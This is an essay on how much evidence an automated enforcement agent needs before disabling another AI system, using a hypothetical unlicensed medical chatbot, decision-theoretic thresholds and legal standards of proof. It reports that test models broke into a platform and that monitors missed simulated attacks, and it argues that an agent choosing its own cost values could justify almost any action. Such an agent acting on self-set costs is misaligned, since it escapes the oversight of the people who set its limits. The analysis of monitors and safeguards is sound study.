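# Evidentiary standards for an automated agent that disables other AI systems

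## What an automated enforcement agent does, and the two ways it can be wrong

An automated enforcement agent is an AI system that looks for AI deployments breaking a rule and acts to stop them. A deployment is a model in use, such as a chatbot on a clinic's website or a coding assistant inside a bank. The rule may come from a statute, a company's terms of service or a firm's security policy. Spam filters and virus scanners have made small decisions of this kind for decades. An enforcement agent goes further by gathering its own evidence, deciding whether a system has broken the rule and acting against that system, perhaps before any person has looked at the case.

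The main reason to use an automated enforcement agent is speed. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that human inspectors cannot keep up with systems that combine dozens of models and change all the time, because a system has probably changed again by the time they finish inspecting it. Roberto Baldoni, the founding head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, makes a similar argument about defence in an essay for CEPA, a think tank. He writes that when the attacker is an AI agent, a defender may need to block connections and revoke credentials almost instantly.

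The same speed is also dangerous, because an agent that misreads a register could take down hundreds of lawful services within hours. Human officials make mistakes too, so legal systems require evidence of a certain strength before an official acts and give the person affected a way to object. Nobody has settled how much evidence an AI system should need before it disables another one.

### One decision, from alarm to appeal

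In a hypothetical case, a country requires anyone who offers the public a model above a certain size to hold a licence, and its regulator keeps a register of licensed models. The regulator also runs an enforcement agent that searches the internet for large models missing from the register. The agent finds a website where a model answers medical questions, such as whether two drugs interact or how much paracetamol a child of a given weight can take. The answers are as fluent and detailed as a large model's, and the register has no entry for the site.

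The target is the model behind the website, and the operator is whoever runs it. So far the agent has only an alarm, a signal that the case should be examined. Alarms usually come from crude tests, and this one comes from comparing a list of websites with a list of licences.

The agent then investigates by putting test questions to the model to estimate its size, searching the register under other company names and checking whether an exemption applies. Marino and Lane, who propose an automated "Inspector" for checking whether an AI system complies with the law, set conditions for the information such a tool relies on, and these also suit this agent. The information has to cover every fact that bears on the rule, including the system's intended use (which can determine which rules apply) and whether it is open source (which can exempt it). It has to be current, so the agent cannot rely on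 yesterday's copy of the register. Information from parties the inspector has no reason to trust also has to be verifiable, and verifying it without examining the system directly remains an unsolved technical problem. An agent looking at a stranger's website from outside sees even less of a system than a regulator's inspector, which Marino and Lane note may by design see less than the developer does.

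Then the agent has to identify what it has found. The website may only pass questions along to a model on another company's servers, and that company may hold a valid licence. Attribution means establishing which system carried out an act and who operates that system.

If the agent still believes that it has found a violation, it chooses a response. It could write to the operator and wait, or ask the hosting company to suspend the site. With enough access, it could pause the model, which stops it temporarily but keeps its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), data and logs intact, or it could delete the model. The operator receives notice of what happened, under which rule and on what evidence. Marino and Lane want their Inspector to name the provision breached and the part of the system at fault, because whoever must repair the system can't tell from a bare verdict of "non-compliant"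 what to fix. An operator needs the same details to contest the verdict. The last step is appeal, in which someone other than the agent reviews the case and can order the service restored.

Notice can go out a month before any action if the medical site seems harmless, but it may have to follow the shutdown if the site is telling parents to give ten times the safe dose.

### Wrongful actions, misses and collateral damage

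A wrongful action, or false positive, is an action against a target that broke no rule. The agent could make this mistake with the medical site in several ways. The operator might be a hospital group whose licence is in its parent company's name. The licence might have come through on Tuesday and not yet appear in the register, which publishes new entries on Fridays. Or the model might be below the size limit but sound like a larger one because its makers trained it on a larger model's answers.

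A miss, or false negative, is a failure to act against a target that did break a rule. If the site really is unlicensed, its operator might fool the agent by displaying a licence number copied from someone else's entry, or by recognising the agent's test questions and routing them to a small, lawful model. The agent can also miss by waiting for better evidence while the site goes on handing out doses for another month.

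With the same evidence, an agent can reduce wrongful actions only by missing more violators, and vice versa. An agent that never acts commits no wrongful actions, while one that disables every model it cannot find in the register will miss very few violators. Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error. The agent can also make both errors at once if it correctly concludes that an unlicensed model exists but disables the wrong machine, perhaps because the internet address was reassigned to a new customer the day before. An innocent operator then loses a service, and the unlicensed model keeps running.

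Marino and Lane use "false positive" in the opposite sense, for a violator that their Inspector wrongly passes as compliant, because their tool tests for compliance. They consider that error especially harmful and worry less about needless repairs to a lawful system. This ranking is reasonable for their purpose because their remedy is a second program, the "Mechanic", which repairs the defect by, for example, filtering a dataset or retraining a model. A needless repair wastes effort and may break something, but the system is supposed to work afterward. An agent that switches off a stranger's medical service does a different kind of harm, so applying the ranking to it would require a new argument.

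Collateral damage is harm to people or systems other than the target, and it can happen even when the agent is right about the target. Suppose the site is unlicensed and the agent has the correct server suspended. That server also holds a clinic's appointment book, which becomes unavailable, and a night nurse who had been checking doses against the model can no longer do so. More certainty about the missing licence would not have prevented this harm. The agent also needed to know who and what depended on the server.

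### Four legal standards of proof

American law requires more certainty when more is at stake, and four of its standards are useful for comparison. Probable cause, which police need for an arrest or a search warrant, means a reasonable factual basis for believing that someone committed an offence or that a search will turn up evidence of one. It can fall short of "more likely than not". Preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in civil suits, means more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable, and courts require it before the state ends a parent's rights or commits someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, must leave the jury firmly convinced. Preponderance corresponds to a probability above one half, but courts have generally declined to put percentages on the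 other three.

In the medical case, the gap in the register and the fluent answers might together amount to probable cause, which would justify a closer look. If a search under the names of every related company also found nothing, the evidence could reach a preponderance. If the hosting company then confirmed the model's size, and the regulator's staff confirmed that no licence or exemption covered it, the evidence might be clear and convincing. How much evidence the agent should need depends on what action it intends to take.

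### Stopping one's own system and reaching into someone else's

Almost all the automated enforcement tools that exist in late 2026 stop systems that the enforcer owns or controls. Baldoni proposes a similar boundary. He argues that governments should let providers take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as suspending a program or revoking its access, within limits set in advance. Entering an adversary's or another country's infrastructure should require government authorisation. This boundary makes practical sense because an owner has the logs, can tell customers apart and can turn a system back on, while an outsider usually can't do any of this. There is also a legal reason, since anyone in the United States who enters another person's computer without authorisation risks prosecution under the federal computer-crime statute.

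Automated account bans are the oldest and most familiar tool. Online platforms routinely let software suspend users before any employee has seen the case. A ban applies only to the company's own service, but it can affect a customer in much the same way as a shutdown. If the medical website rented its model from an AI company over the internet, the company could cut off the site's access to the model by closing one account.

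AI companies have also begun to monitor their own models with other models. After its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI paired its monitors with automatic alerts to staff. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes as it reasons. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's stated goal is to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems, but it has not yet done so. The 30-minute rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because staff should stop the activity if they are still in doubt. OpenAI can accept this because it owns the experiment, and a needless pause would only delay it. At the medical site, the same rule would shut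 down a hospital if nobody responded to an alert within 30 minutes.

Such monitors also miss many attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test Anthropic reported in connection with its model Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten trials, the monitoring never caught 20 of the 40 simulated attacks and consistently caught only 8. These figures don't show how often the monitor would flag harmless work.

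Businesses can buy shut-off products for the AI agents they run themselves. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes one that works in stages close to those of the medical case. The customer first registers each agent under a unique identity. A detector watches the agents' traffic for trouble, such as leaks of personal data or attempts to gain extra privileges, and flags what it finds. A person must then review the agent's history before either clearing the flags or quarantining the agent, which cuts off its access to the models it depends on. The customer can reverse a quarantine in seconds. Attribution is easier than in the medical case because each request carries a verified token showing which agent sent it, while the unlicensed medical model carries no such token.

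Other vendors differ in how much they automate. Okta, which sells identity management, offers a kill switch for AI agents that only an administrator can activate. Policy violations and odd behaviour do not trigger it, and access tokens an agent already holds keep working until they expire unless someone revokes them. Palo Alto Networks' *Create Remediation Credentials* explains how a customer can, on some platforms, authorise the firm's security software to take risky agents offline. In both cases the agents belong to the customer.

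Government-ordered shutdown of the most powerful models is still only a proposal in the United States. The AI Kill Switch Act, which was in committee in late November 2026 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order one. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the Act would still depend on the companies' cooperation. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed the more drastic step of making AI chips that run only with a valid "operating license". Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against people determined to bypass it. In the medical case, the regulator would no longer have to find the unlicensed model and prove anything about it, because the model would not start until its operator had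 shown a right to run it. An error in the licensing records would then stop a lawful service without anyone deciding to act against it.

The closest existing authority for interfering with other people's computers is a presidential memorandum from August, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). It sets up a programme in which vetted American companies, under federal control, may spy on, disrupt or destroy the computer systems of foreign criminal groups. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before it begins, and they may not approve one likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. A company that finds it has hit an American's system by mistake must stop at once and report to the government.

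The memorandum is less demanding about proof. Its public text sets no standard for concluding that a target belongs to a criminal group and leaves target identification to procedures that officials were to write, partly in line with a classified annex. The only presumption it states favours action, because officials are to assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The public text does not require anyone to notify the owner of a wrongly targeted system, and it gives that owner no right enforceable in court. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that in mid-October the government was still finding people to lead the programme, and that payment and legal protections for the companies remained unresolved.

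The memorandum does not mention AI, and Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that it does not prohibit the use of AI agents. The administration has shown some interest in using them. The national cyber strategy of March 2026, quoted in Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*, promises agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption". *AI-Cyber Operations* warns of off-target effects and calls for safeguards before any such use, including trials on simulated networks, tamper-proof logs and a narrower list of permitted targets.

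In a November 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer describes AI built to hunt down other AI as a speculative idea. As of early December 2026, no government or company has publicly authorised an AI agent to enter other people's systems and disable the AI running there. Such authorisation may exist in classified programmes. Just Security cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model in offensive cyber operations.

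The August memorandum would not authorize the regulator's agent to act in the medical case, because it applies to foreign criminal gangs, not to a hospital group with a paperwork problem. Without a new law, the agent could at most collect evidence and take it to someone who already controls the machine, most likely the hosting company, which would then have to decide whether to believe the agent.

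## How certain the agent should be, given what each error costs

When the regulator's agent finishes investigating the medical site, it assigns a probability p to the site breaking the licensing rule. Suppose its only options are to have the site suspended or to hold back. Which option does less harm depends on p and on how much harm each kind of error would do.

Let W be the cost of a wrongful action, and let M be the harm that acting prevents if the violation is real. Suspending the site is a mistake if the site is lawful, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)W. Holding back is a mistake if the site really is unlicensed, so its expected cost is pM. Acting is better when

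(1 − p)W < pM

Adding pW to both sides gives W < p(W + M), and dividing by W + M gives the action threshold:

p > W/(W + M)

If the site belongs to a hobbyist and a few hundred people use it to ask about vitamins, officials might judge that wrongly closing it would do about as much harm as leaving an unlicensed model running. Then W = M and the threshold is 0.5, the same as the preponderance standard.

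If nurses in a hospital group use the site to check doses, officials might put the harm of wrongly suspending it (W) at nine times the harm of leaving a violator running (M), which raises the threshold for suspension to 90% certainty. Suppose the agent has found 100 such sites and is 80% sure that each is a violator. Suspending them all would stop about 80 violators and close about 20 lawful services. Counting M as one unit, this would prevent 80 units of harm and cause 180. At 95% certainty, it would prevent 95 units and cause 45.

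The violation could also be trivial. The hospital group's licence might have lapsed last week over an unpaid fee, while the model is still the one the regulator approved. Suspension would prevent almost no harm, so W might be 99 times M, and the agent would need to be 99% sure. By contrast, OpenAI's 30-minute rule implies a threshold well below one half, because a needless pause does the company so little harm.

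The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to M, so multiplying both by the same number does not change it. Lawyers usually justify the high standard of proof in criminal trials by the high stakes, but the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow objects in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too. Similarly, the agent does not need more proof for a medical site with ten times as many users if both errors become ten times as harmful.

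M is also smaller than the harm an unlicensed model does, because even an unlicensed model gives some people useful answers, which a suspension takes away. Kaplow makes this subtraction when he analyses decisions to permit or forbid an activity. Let B be the value of the service to its users and H the harm that an unlicensed version does. A wrongful suspension loses B, so W = B. A correct one prevents H but also loses B, so M = H − B. If lawful and unlawful sites are equally useful, the threshold simplifies to B/H. A service worth 9 units a week that would do 10 units of harm if unlicensed has a threshold of 0.9. If H is smaller than B, the threshold is above 1, and on these numbers the agent should leave the site alone even when it is certain of the violation. Collateral damage, such as the loss of the clinic's appointment book on the same server, raises the threshold because it adds to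 W and reduces M.

### Kaplan's formula and Blackstone's ratio

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* give his rule as convict when P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where P is the probability of guilt, Di is the disutility (badness expressed as a number) of convicting an innocent person, and Dg is the disutility of acquitting a guilty one. Substituting W for Di and M for Dg, then multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by W, gives the action threshold, W/(W + M). Kaplan thought the rule explained why courts demand more proof in criminal cases than in civil ones, since people usually consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal.

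The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. This is the best-known statement of how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 0.91. Günther (2026) reaches the same figure for murder in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*. He supposes, for illustration, that every three years in prison add one unit of severity, which makes a wrongful 30-year sentence ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

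Blackstone's ratio compares numbers of people, though, and a threshold of 0.91 does not guarantee ten misses for every wrongful action. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that the same threshold can produce any ratio, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries tell them apart from the innocent.

The same is true of an enforcement agent. Suppose it examines 1,000 sites and finds 500 strong cases with a p of 0.95 and 500 weak ones with a p of 0.02. With a threshold of 0.91, it suspends all the strong cases, about 25 of them wrongly, and misses about 10 violators among the weak ones. Wrongful suspensions outnumber misses, yet every decision was right given the costs. If p in the weak cases were 0.90 instead, the agent would miss about 450 violators, or 18 for each wrongful suspension. To get ten misses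 for each wrongful suspension in the original example, a regulator would have to leave about 165 of the strong cases alone, although nearly all of them are violators. The regulator should therefore set the threshold from the costs, not tune the agent to produce a chosen ratio of errors.

*Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, by Pi, Parisi and Luppi, collects the ratios that American courts have endorsed and proposes using them to calculate numerical standards of proof, which judges would give to juries. This works if a court that endorses ten to one is comparing how bad the two errors are, but not if it is predicting or demanding a certain number of each.

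There is also little reason to copy Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) examines the arguments for his principle and finds none of them fully persuasive today. The American public may not share the principle either. Criminal Legal News reports on surveys of more than 10,000 people, analysed by Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell in 2022, in which respondents regarded convicting the innocent and freeing the guilty as equally serious. Equal costs would put the threshold at 0.5. Neither Blackstone's ratio nor the surveys can supply W and M for an enforcement agent, however, because both concern criminal punishment, and closing a dose checker does a different kind of damage from jailing someone.

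### Deterrence and the chilling of lawful services

Kaplan's rule takes the case in front of the jury as given. Kaplow objects that a standard of proof also changes how people behave before any case arises. A lower threshold makes punishment more likely for people who do harm, which deters some of them. It also makes punishment more likely for people whose harmless conduct looks suspicious, and some of them give up a useful activity, an effect Kaplow calls chilling.

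In Kaplow's example, lowering the threshold raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110, which deters people who stood to gain between 100 and 110 from the act. If the act does 300 of harm to others, society gains almost 200 each time someone is deterred. The expected penalty for a harmless act that resembles it rises from 10 to 12, and each person who gives up such an act loses a benefit of about 11. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how many people of each kind it deters. Kaplow finds almost no connection between the best threshold in such a setting and the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

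This objection has less force against an agent that stops a service than against a court that fines or imprisons someone for a past act. Kaplow separately analyses decisions about future conduct, such as licences and injunctions, and his analysis of these comes close to W/(W + M). A shutdown mainly prevents future harm, but operators who know about the agent will still consider it when deciding what to offer. Kaplow treats revoking a driving licence for drunk driving as a mixed case, because it both keeps the driver off the road and discourages others, and he adds the two sets of effects together.

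A simple version of that sum uses two more quantities. Let D be the value of the violations that a correct suspension deters elsewhere, and K the value of the lawful services that a wrongful one scares off. The threshold then becomes

(W + K)/(W + K + M + D)

At the hospital site, W = 9 and M = 1, so the threshold is 0.9. If each wrongful suspension also deters 9 units of lawful services (K = 9) and correct ones deter no harm (D = 0), the threshold rises to 18/19, or about 0.95. If each correct suspension instead deters 8 units of harm (D = 8) and wrongful ones deter no lawful services (K = 0), it falls to 9/18, or 0.5. If K = 9 and D = 1, the harm from a wrongful suspension and the harm from a missed one both double, so the threshold stays at 0.9.

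D and K are hard to estimate, partly because they depend on the threshold itself. If a very strict threshold already leaves lawful operators with nothing to fear, making it stricter would encourage no new services. Kaplow also shows that demanding more proof can increase the number of wrongful findings. It weakens deterrence, so people commit more harmful acts, which lead to more investigations and more chances of blaming the wrong person.

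Nobody has measured either effect for an enforcement agent. In the medical case, chilling seems to be the larger one. A small clinic that expects a modest benefit from a dose checker may drop the idea after reading that the regulator shut down a neighbouring clinic's checker by mistake, while an operator who can move an unlicensed model to another country overnight has less to fear from a suspension. Even if chilling is larger, the threshold rises above W/(W + M) only when K/D is greater than W/M. At the hobbyist's site, where W = M, K only has to be larger than D. At the hospital site, K would have to be more than nine times D, and if it were only twice D, the threshold would fall slightly.

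### When the possible harm is enormous

The formula has the uncomfortable consequence that if the possible harm is large enough, the agent may act on almost no evidence. This is the argument from catastrophe. Suppose an alarm indicates that the medical site's model is helping someone make a virus that could cause a pandemic, and officials put M at a million times W. The threshold is then about one in a million. Almost any oddity, such as a few questions about viruses from an anonymous user, would meet it, and the agent could suspend nearly every medical model it examined.

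Part of the argument is sound. Kaplow accepts that a low threshold is right when the possible harm is extreme and little useful activity is at risk. He compares this to cheap, safe treatments, which doctors may sensibly give to patients with only a small chance of needing them. If the agent were only asking the hosting company to look at a log, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a pandemic would be ample reason. But the same arithmetic appears to justify closing a hospital's service.

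One reply is that acting on slight evidence encourages people to plant alarms. Suppose 2 alarms in every million are genuine, just enough to make acting on them worthwhile. Once people learn that the agent suspends a site on such slight evidence, competitors and pranksters will supply it, since anyone can type suspicious questions into a rival's chatbot. If they add nine million fake alarms to the original million, the genuine share falls to 2 in ten million, and the agent should no longer act on them. Governments can plant evidence too, and Kaplow gives this as a reason for a high standard of proof where officials might want to attack political opponents.

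But whoever invents an alarm can also choose how terrible to make it look, and a large enough apparent harm M outweighs any number of fakes. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an astronomical reward. The reply therefore works best as a rule about evidence, under which the agent ignores signals that anyone can easily fake, however alarming they are. The rule gives the agent no reason to ignore a record that an outsider could not have forged.

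Estimates of M are also unreliable. If officials misjudge W/M by a factor of two at the hospital site, the threshold moves from 0.9 to about 0.82 or 0.95. Misjudging the harm of a pandemic by a factor of a thousand can move the threshold from one in a million to one in a thousand, and no agent has enough experience of pandemics to know whether a case meets either threshold. The true harm could as easily be larger than the estimate as smaller, so this uncertainty doesn't show that holding back is safer. A better argument for holding back is that an agent that examines thousands of sites and acts on those with the highest estimates will mostly pick cases where it has overestimated the harm. Officials can correct for this by discounting extreme estimates, but an ordinary discount still leaves a very low threshold.

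Loss of trust limits the argument more effectively, because the harm it does grows with M. The regulator's agent relies on hosting companies to carry out its requests, and after several false alarms they may stop doing so. Suppose a wrongful action does direct damage w and also raises the chance that a later catastrophe of size M goes ahead by one percentage point. Then W is w + 0.01M, and the threshold cannot fall below 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, however large M is. That is about ten thousand times higher than one in a million, though still far below one half, and it depends on a guess about how much trust one mistake destroys.

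The same calculation applies when the action itself could be catastrophic. Breaking into another country's systems, for example, might provoke a military response. If a wrongful intrusion carries a 10% risk of harm as great as the harm it was meant to prevent, the confidence required to act can't fall below about 9%. Suspending a medical website carries no such risk, so this objection applies mainly to drastic action on critical systems.

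Günther avoids the problem by treating a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal, because only the conviction inflicts undeserved punishment. The threshold is then always above 0.5. He assumes that a judge aims only to give people the punishment they deserve and spare them punishment they don't, and he deliberately leaves out the benefit of stopping dangerous people. An enforcement agent exists to stop dangerous systems, so that assumption does not fit it. A legislature could still impose a minimum threshold of 0.5 as a safeguard against abuse, if it accepted that the agent would sometimes hold back when acting would reduce expected harm.

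The replies allow the agent to act on slight evidence when the precaution would do little harm, and to suspend a system at a probability well below 0.5 when the evidence is hard to fake, but they do not support closing a hospital's service because of a few strange questions.

### One mistake, copied a thousand times

A regulator would probably run many copies of the agent, all with the same weights, instructions and copy of the register. Suppose 1,000 copies each examine one site, find a p of 0.9 and suspend the system there. If their errors were independent, like those of 1,000 inspectors trained in different places, about 100 suspensions would be wrongful, and the number would almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If a single fault could affect all the copies, such as a register that failed to update on Friday, there might instead be a 90% chance that every suspension is correct and a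 10% chance that every one is wrong.

The threshold formula treats the two cases alike because the expected number of wrongful suspensions is 100 in both, but the harm differs. When a few dose checkers go offline, nurses can turn to others, and the regulator's staff can handle the complaints within a day. If 1,000 go offline together, there may be no others left, and the appeals will take weeks. W is therefore larger for the thousandth suspension than for the first, and a copy that considers only its own case cannot account for this.

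Security software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to machines around the world within a short time, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate.

A shared fault can make every copy wrongly confident, so raising the threshold offers little protection. A cap on simultaneous actions offers more. If the copies together may have only 20 suspensions awaiting review, a fault that affects every case closes at most 20 lawful sites before a person looks. If staff confirm that even one of the 20 is a real violation, they can rule out a fault that makes every case wrong. Finding a fault that affects only some cases, such as every hospital with a parent company, takes a larger and more varied sample.

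A cap delays action against real violators. If all 1,000 sites are violators and staff review 20 a day, the last one keeps running for about 50 days. The regulator can shorten the delay by raising the cap as checks confirm the agent's decisions, and by taking the most dangerous sites first. It should also expect violators to fill the queue with decoys, so it needs to keep some places free for urgent cases. The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, since 1,000 copies with a cap of 20 each could still suspend 20,000 sites.

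### Who should set W and M

An agent that chose its own values for W and M could justify almost any action. If it is only 30% sure that the medical site is unlicensed, it can justify acting by deciding that M is at least two and a third times W, and an agent trained to catch violators would have a reason to do so. Kaplow describes a similar problem with human enforcers, whose promotions may depend on the number of cases they win or the fines they collect. Someone who wants a site closed can also manipulate the agent's estimate of M by planting material that makes the danger look worse.

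American courts treat the choice of standard as a public decision. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a New York law that let the state end parents' rights over their children on a preponderance of the evidence. The Court ruled five to four that the state needed at least clear and convincing evidence, because the loss was permanent and wrongly ending those rights was worse for the family than wrongly preserving them. The majority described a standard of proof as partly "a societal judgment about how the risk of error should be distributed". It also wrote that the standard "necessarily must be calibrated in advance", so that both sides know how the risk is shared, a passage quoted in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*.

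Kaplan favoured more flexibility. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he held that how bad each error is depends on the crime and even on the defendant. A defendant's criminal record could rationally affect that judgment, but he approved of keeping it from the jury because it might lead jurors to convict an innocent person. The notes suggest that this is inconsistent with his wish to tell jurors about mandatory minimum sentences, which also affect how bad each error is. His worry about criminal records applies to an enforcement agent too. If the medical site's operator had paid a fine two years earlier, an agent free to set W might decide that closing this operator's services mattered less, and so accept weaker evidence that the operator had offended again.

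A legislature or regulator could instead publish values for broad classes of service and violation. It should hear from operators and their users, who bear most of W, and from the people whom unlicensed models might harm, who bear most of M. An official who is blamed for every miss but seldom hears about wrongful shutdowns will tend to set W too low. Companies that run enforcement agents on their own services will tend to set W too high when a shutdown costs them revenue and the harm from a missed violation falls on strangers.

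The agent would still report the facts that determine a site's class, such as how many people use it and whether a hospital depends on it. Where it could not find out, it would assume the site was important. Fixed classes will sometimes give the wrong threshold. For example, the hospital group might be using the medical site in a drug trial that nobody considered when drawing up the classes. In that case, the agent should refer the decision to the regulator's staff, with the evidence it has, rather than invent a value of its own.

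## Turning a detector's alarm into a probability

The threshold formula uses p, the probability of a violation, which the agent can't observe directly. At the medical site, it observes only a gap in the register and answers that sound like a large model's. The agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate p from observations like these.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 0.9 is 9 to 1 and 0.05 is 1 to 19. In odds form, the rule is

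odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of examined deployments that are in violation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the target is in violation than if it is not.

Suppose 5% of medical sites are unlicensed, so the odds start at 1 to 19. Nearly every unlicensed site is missing from the register, but so are 10% of the lawful ones, because their licences are in another company's name or came through after Friday's update. A missing entry is therefore ten times as probable for an unlicensed site, and it raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. Counting gives the same answer: out of 1,000 sites, 50 are unlicensed and 950 are lawful, so the agent finds 50 + 95 = 145 missing, of which 50 are unlicensed. Suppose the agent then estimates the model's size,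 and such estimates exceed the legal limit four times as often for unlicensed sites as for lawful ones. An estimate above the limit raises the odds to 40 to 19, or 68%.

Nearly every violator is missing the entry, but lawful sites are so much more common that, based on that sign alone, the site is still more likely lawful than not. This effect grows stronger as violations become rarer, and it would have been extreme for a government programme intended to search most of the internet.

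### DARPA's attempt to automate the removal of botnets

A botnet is a large collection of infected devices that an attacker controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. In August 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's research agency, invited proposals for software agents that would find botnet devices on other people's networks and neutralise the malware on them. The announcement, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), explains that most infected devices are on neutral third parties' networks, that cleaning them up one by one is too slow, and that existing ways of striking back are too imprecise. The agents had to work even if the owners neither knew about the infection nor helped remove it. They were meant to target malware, not AI models, but no other public programme has come as close to building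 an automated enforcement agent for strangers' machines.

DARPA divided the work into three phases of 16 months and set targets for each.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's internet addresses examined | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying devices | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Agent code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Simulated network layouts for testing the agents | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
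| Rules of operation | no target | formally specified | formally verified |

Formal verification proves mathematically that code does what its specification requires. The rules of operation were to state where an agent could go, what it could do there and when it had to stop. Some kinds of network or device could be off limits, and the teams building the detectors had to supply the information an agent needed to respect those limits. An agent also had to shut itself down cleanly once it finished its task or found that the network had no botnet. The agent would still have intruded on a wrongly flagged network, but it would have a chance to notice the mistake before it disabled anything.

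*Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (Keromytis, 2017), a set of briefing slides by the programme's manager, includes answers to bidders' questions. Asked whether an agent could disrupt an infected network's legitimate traffic, Keromytis replied that DARPA preferred to minimise side effects, and that developers had to understand and measure any they could not avoid. Critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid was within the programme's scope, and the rules of operation would determine whether and how an agent acted there. An agent could stay on a network only for a limited time. The legal authority to use the agents fell outside the programme, which planned to hand its technology to agencies that already had that authority. Contractors would evaluate their own work first, then DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory would check it independently.

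These are serious safeguards, but verified code can still act on a wrong classification. A proof could establish that the agent never disables software on a device it has classified as a hospital's, but not that it recognises every hospital device. DARPA relied on the accuracy of its detectors for that, and it set a lower standard of assurance for them than for the rules.

DARPA went ahead with the programme and, at the end of August 2018, awarded the security firm Packet Forensics $1.2 million to work on detection, according to Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Find Botnets Before They Attack* (2018). The article described the eventual goal as a system that would work without human involvement. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), a budget document, lists about $15 million for the programme in fiscal 2018 and $19 million in 2019, and requests $22.5 million for 2020. DARPA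 planned to test the agents in synthetic environments first and in contained ones the following year. In July 2020, DARPA's acting director told reporters that the programme was making progress, according to Munoz's *DARPA sees 'rich space' for advanced AI in cyber operations*. The security company Trail of Bits received a further contract in January 2021, according to SAM Daily's *Award Notice for Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (2021).

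There is little public information about the programme after that. *Supply Chain Dilemmas* (Scherlis, 2021), an October presentation by the director of the DARPA office responsible, still lists the programme. The slides describe accomplishments for several other projects but none for this one. DARPA's web page for the programme, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, states that it "is now complete" and gives no results. There seems to be no public record of whether the detectors reached 95% or whether any agency has used the agents on a real network.

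### What 95% accuracy is worth when violators are rare

Neither the announcement nor the slides split "accuracy" into false alarms and misses. If one deployment in a thousand breaks the rule, a detector that never raises an alarm is correct for 99.9% of deployments, which exceeds DARPA's final target even though the detector misses every violation.

A more useful reading is that the detector flags 95% of violators (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of lawful deployments (its specificity). This is an assumption, since DARPA did not define the figure that way. Suppose a regulator's agent uses such a detector to examine 1,000,000 deployments, of which 1,000 are violators. It flags 950 of the violators and misses 50. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 lawful deployments, which is 49,950. Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are correct, a precision of about 1.9%. An agent that suspended every deployment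 it flagged would wrongly suspend more than 52 lawful deployments for each violator it stopped.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. A violator is 19 times as likely as a lawful deployment to trigger the alarm (0.95/0.05 = 19), so an alarm raises the odds of a violation from 1:999 to 19:999. The alarm is good evidence, but a violation is still unlikely because the starting odds were so low.

The agent can run more tests. If the tests are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 19, each positive result multiplies the odds by 19.

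| Positive tests in a row | Violators still flagged | Lawful deployments still flagged | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 2 | about 903 | about 2,498 | 26.5% |
| 3 | about 857 | about 125 | 87.3% |
| 4 | about 815 | about 6 | 99.2% |

The probability of a violation exceeds 95% only after four positive tests. Three positives leave it just below the 90% threshold for suspending the hospital group's dose checker. Four would justify suspension, but requiring all four to be positive would miss about 185 of the 1,000 violators, because each test misses some.

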